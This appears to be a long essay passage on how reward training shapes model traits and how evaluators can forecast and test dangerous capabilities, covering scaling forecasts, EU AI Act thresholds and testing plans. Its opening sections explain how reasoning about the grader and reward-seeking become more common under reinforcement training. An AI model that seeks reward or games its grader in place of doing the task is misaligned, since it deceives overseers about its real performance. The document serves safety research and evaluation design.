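Here z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training changes the answer's weight. Bars mark averages. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it reasons about the grader in 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, or 30% overall. If training doubles the weight of correct answers, the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 1.5, so the trait's frequency rises by about 3 points, to 33%. Reasoning about the grader becomes more common because it tends to accompany correct answers, whether or not it helped to produce them. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the changes in models trained with GRPO.

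Teun van der Weij and others develop a similar approach in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reward training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind benefits from 100 updates, while working out what the grader wants could benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

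Training a model only to predict pushes it to show a trait exactly as often as the text does, because that minimizes code length. If 3% of the answers in its data discuss a grader, training moves the model towards 3% from above or below, whereas reward training can keep increasing a trait for as long as it accompanies higher rewards. This difference is probably the best reason to think that pure predictors are safer. It is a weaker reason if the training text includes a lot of writing by reward-trained models, since a good predictor will learn their habits too.

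### A loop and a set of tools

It takes very little code to turn a predictor into an agent. A program gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far, then prompts it to predict the next command a skilled engineer would type. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. The model's weights don't change, and the goal comes from the prompt. The user could connect the model to real computers and have it continue the laboratory log for the 2041 paper, instead of asking for the paper itself.

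A program can turn a system that only estimates probabilities into an agent. It could list ten possible actions, use the system to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. The program then supplies the planner and goal that AIXI adds to Solomonoff's predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their Predictor this way, and want the surrounding code to be open to inspection and to check each action for harm. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and a separate Predictor forecasts the consequences. Someone who wanted to cause harm could leave out that check.

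Base models are probably not very good agents yet, because small errors add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 200 steps without a mistake in only about 2% of attempts. A faithful predictor that has made mistakes may also go on to make more, because the record now looks like the work of a careless engineer, and the most accurate continuation may contain further mistakes. Reward training can teach a model to recover from its mistakes, so developers who want capable agents have a strong reason to use it despite its effect on what the model pursues.

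## What safety evaluations can anticipate

Evaluators who accept step 6 of the argument from compression to danger still have to decide which tests to run. Before testing a model, an evaluator may know how well it compresses some sample of text, how much computation was used to train it, and roughly what data it learned from. Researchers can use such information to forecast a larger model's loss very accurately and its average ability fairly well. Forecasts of a single ability are much less reliable, and no one seems to have published a test of such a forecast for a hazardous ability in a model that didn't exist yet.

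### Loss and average scores

The open project Marin used one recipe to train a series of language models, called Delphi, at increasing scales. The page for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes a forecast that Marin registered in advance. A curve based on small models predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less computation than that model's training run.

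Even this error is large compared with the effect of one rare skill. At a loss of 3 bits per token, a 0.2% error is 0.006 bits, more than 100 times the skill's effect in the earlier calculation.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's future benchmark scores from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. These averages combine tasks where accuracy improves steadily with tasks where it levels off or gets worse. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that earlier forecasting methods hadn't been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the skills that worry evaluators.

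Compute alone gives a rough idea of what a model could achieve after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best attainable scores for a given amount of pretraining have mostly stayed stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where they keep rising. If hacking performance rises in the same way, a compute threshold that is adequate today could soon be too high.

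### Forecasting an ability that every small model lacks

Forecasts of a specific ability are hardest when all the available models score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. A standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all problems in the AIME mathematics competition, but it solved 12%.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models part of the answer. They show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and measure how its accuracy rises with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, their formula is

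$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the share of the solution revealed, and σ is the S-shaped curve that compressors use to mix predictions. The table uses invented numbers to show why this helps.

| Share of solution shown | Small model | Model with ten times the computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.2% | 1.8% |
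| 30% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% | 88% |

On a test of 100 questions, the scores in the first row could easily be due to luck. The other rows show a clear difference, and together they imply that ten times the computation helps as much as revealing another 20% of the solution. A model with 1,000 times the small model's computation should therefore solve about half the problems without a hint.

Across five families of models and three benchmarks, the forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for standard curves. One version of the method, in which a stronger model influences the choice of each token, predicted the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K (25.9%) to within 3 points, using only models with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecasts were much worse when van Adrichem and colleagues trained each small model only once (an average error of 10.2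 points instead of 3.3), but repeating small runs takes little compute.

The method needs a correct solution to every problem, and there is none for a network that nobody has broken into. Once one model succeeds, evaluators could give weaker models part of its attack as a hint and forecast when they will succeed too, which could be useful for models with downloadable weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying successful attempts this way, but they haven't tried hints on safety tests.

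Fine-tuning can also reveal an ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples of a task. Models given more examples began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, that is, when they were weaker. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

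The study made its forecasts using only models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on two other language tests. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats per token (about 0.14 bits) of the true loss. That margin is generous, because when the study applied the method to Llama 2 and a hard programming test, a gap of 0.15 nats separated the 70-billion-parameter model from the size at which success was predicted to begin, about 325 billion.

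Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. That seriously limits forecasts of hacking.

### Warning signs during training

A developer could also watch for early signs of an ability while a model trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, a simple ability to predict B when A reappears in a text that earlier contained "A B". A model first needs an internal component that looks back at the previous token, so Howe used the appearance of this component as an early warning of induction.

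In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, the alarm came a median of 975 steps (about 15% of training) before the ability appeared. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms came (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained 33 models that couldn't learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because their networks had too few layers. The alarm went off in all ten of the models that learned an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. Howe then required an early improvement in the model's behaviour as well as the internal component, and the combined alarm went off in none of the 33. With only 33 trials, however, the true false-alarm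 rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

The improved rule multiplies the step at which the alarm goes off by 1.19, so if the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the ability should appear around step 5,950. In a final test with a learning rate that Howe hadn't used before, all five models gained the ability within the predicted range.

Howe's trained models had at most two layers, and induction is one of the few abilities with a known precursor. Nobody has identified a similar precursor for writing exploits. Leading developers also train their largest models once, without comparison runs in which the ability can't form, so they couldn't directly measure false alarms at that scale.

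### Rare answers and help for users

After training, an evaluator may still test too few requests to see a rare but dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a finished model will behave when it gets far more requests than evaluators can test. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a version of Claude write as many as 100,000 requests for instructions. They then measured how likely the tested model was to give a particular harmful answer to each request.

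This probability can also be expressed as a code length. Suppose the harmful answer takes 15 bits to encode after the most effective of 100 requests, and 12 bits after the most effective of 1,000. Under the pattern they found, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the number of bits by about the same factor, here 0.8. After the most effective of 100,000 requests, the answer would take about 7.7 bits, a chance of about 1 in 200.

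In misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, including some with only 100 test requests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They also depend on future requests resembling the test requests, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. The method covers heavier use of the same model and can't forecast the effects of releasing a better one.

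A harmful answer matters most if it lets someone do more than they could with existing tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this harmful uplift and measure it as a ratio, U, of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. Human trials can take months, so they propose estimating uplift for new models from benchmark scores:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

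Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight learned from earlier trials. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams. Evaluators would then run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose forecast exceeds a set limit.

They haven't fitted this formula, and the existing data probably couldn't support it. Of the nine studies they list, only five report a ratio, and the tasks differ. The ratio can also differ between reports on the same model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon, while its report on Claude 4 gives 3.7 Sonnet 1.5 on the same kind of task. A forecast can't be much more accurate than the measurements it relies on, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating dangerous capabilities as "not fully mature".

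### How rules choose what to test

Because these forecasts are so limited, rules mostly rely on simpler criteria. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help developers tell whether their models count as general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Freshfields notes that a draft had set the threshold at 10²².

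A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The compute figure for Parameter Golf, the contest for 16 MB models, is instead based on the assumption that all eight processors ran at full speed for ten minutes.

| Model | Training operations | Meets the EU test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter Golf entry | at most 5 × 10¹⁸ | no |
| Largest Delphi model | about 10²³ | borderline |
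| Large speech transcriber | over 10²³ | yes, but exempt as too narrow |
| DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on nine trillion letters | about 2 × 10²⁴ | no, because it doesn't generate language |

The test is only a guide, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidelines give the example of an exempt model that is above the limit but can only transcribe speech well. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as another likely exemption. It also notes that the guidelines don't define "significant generality", which can bring a model under the law even if it doesn't meet the test.

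These exemptions cover many harmless models, but they depend on how many tasks a model can do, not on how dangerous those tasks are. The DNA model would probably be exempt unless the Commission decided that its uses were varied enough to count as general. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission place a model in the stricter "systemic risk" category because of its capabilities, but only if the model is already general-purpose. The law presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

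Fine-tuning can also escape a provider's duties. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Snell and colleagues brought out some abilities early with only a few hundred examples, which takes far less computation than that.

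The classification has practical consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

AI companies have used effective compute, a measure closer to compression, to decide when to run new tests. It counts better training methods as extra computation. If a new method uses 10²⁴ operations to reach a loss that would have taken the old method 4 × 10²⁴, effective compute has grown fourfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new tests at every doubling, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

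This works well for a series of similar text models and excludes tiny compressors, but it works poorly for a company's first genome model, because loss per letter of DNA can't be compared with loss per token of text. It also misses progress from post-training, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning.

The same companies' frameworks also describe the dangers. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's concern with "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, Anthropic's with models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google's with "high impact cyber attacks". A narrow model could meet such a description, but a company can't use the description to decide when to test a model. One provider's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), explicitly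 covers models trained on DNA, proteins or chemicals. Under it, the provider first runs benchmarks and then assesses whether the models could help design harmful substances. This process would catch a dangerous genome model, and a harmless one would probably need only the benchmarks.

### A 16 MB text compressor

A Parameter Golf entry needs almost no testing. An evaluator could test it once, after training, on an easy exam and a few short programming tasks, with some examples in the prompt. If it does no better than chance, there is no need to test it on hazardous tasks, fine-tune it or give it tools. The evaluator should test again if someone uses the same recipe at a much larger scale.

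The model's training data still matters. Sixteen megabytes can hold thousands of pages of plain text, so a small model trained only on a hazardous subject could retain some dangerous facts. The training text would then be more dangerous than the model.

### A large text model before post-training

Testing a large general model should start before its main training run. The developer can forecast its performance on hacking and biology tasks by measuring how well smaller models do with hints and how many bits they need to encode worked solutions. The developer can then test checkpoints during training to see whether the forecasts are holding up.

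Evaluators should run the full tests at the end of pretraining, before the developer gives many people access or releases the weights. The tests should cover hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, and long tasks that the model must do on its own. Evaluators should give the model worked examples, hundreds of attempts with an automatic checker, brief training on the answer format, and a program that runs its commands.

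Evaluators should lightly fine-tune another copy of the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills, because anyone with the weights could do the same. For each task, they should record how often the model succeeds and how many bits it needs to encode a known solution.

These results don't replace tests of the system after post-training. Jones and colleagues' forecasts, for example, are most useful once a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Keeping the base model inside the company doesn't necessarily remove legal duties either, because the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

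### A large model trained only on biological sequences

A genome model can't answer exam questions, so most tests designed for chatbots don't apply. The first check should come before training, when the developer can still remove the genomes of dangerous viruses. After training, evaluators can compare how well the model compresses sequences from hazardous and harmless groups. Much worse compression of the hazardous sequences would suggest that removing those genomes worked. Evaluators can also check the model's predictions about mutations against existing laboratory measurements.

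A model that compresses its data well doesn't reliably produce working designs, so evaluators also need to test its outputs. They can use harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, and have specialists judge the results. They should fine-tune a copy of the model, in a secure setting, on a small amount of the data excluded from training to see how easily the missing ability returns. They should also let a language model use the genome model as a tool, because the language model may supply the planning the genome model lacks.

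The developer should do all this before releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back. Anyone who later trains the model on new viral data should repeat the tests, even if the training takes little computation.

### Is it wasteful to test every predictor?

Most predictors forecast the weather, compress files or do other harmless work, and thorough testing is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run of AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 if a leading model uses its full token allowance. Ten runs on each of 1,000 models would cost $30 million to $50 million, and nearly all of that would go toward testing models that can't hack.

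Evaluators can start with quick checks and drop most models early. Estimating a model's training computation and reading a description of its data take minutes. Large models trained on varied text and code should advance to the next stage because of their general skills, as should models of any size trained on hazardous subjects, because of what they may know. In that stage, evaluators can measure code length on relevant text and use short tests with hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one attempt per problem with a hint ranked very weak models about as accurately as five or six attempts without one.

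If cheap checks narrowed the 1,000 models to ten, fully testing those ten would cost $300,000 to $500,000. But cheap checks can miss an ability that nobody expected, so evaluators should also fully test a random sample of the models they dropped. If 2% of the dropped models were dangerous, testing 50 of them would cost another $1.5 million to $2.5 million and have a 64% chance of finding at least one dangerous model.
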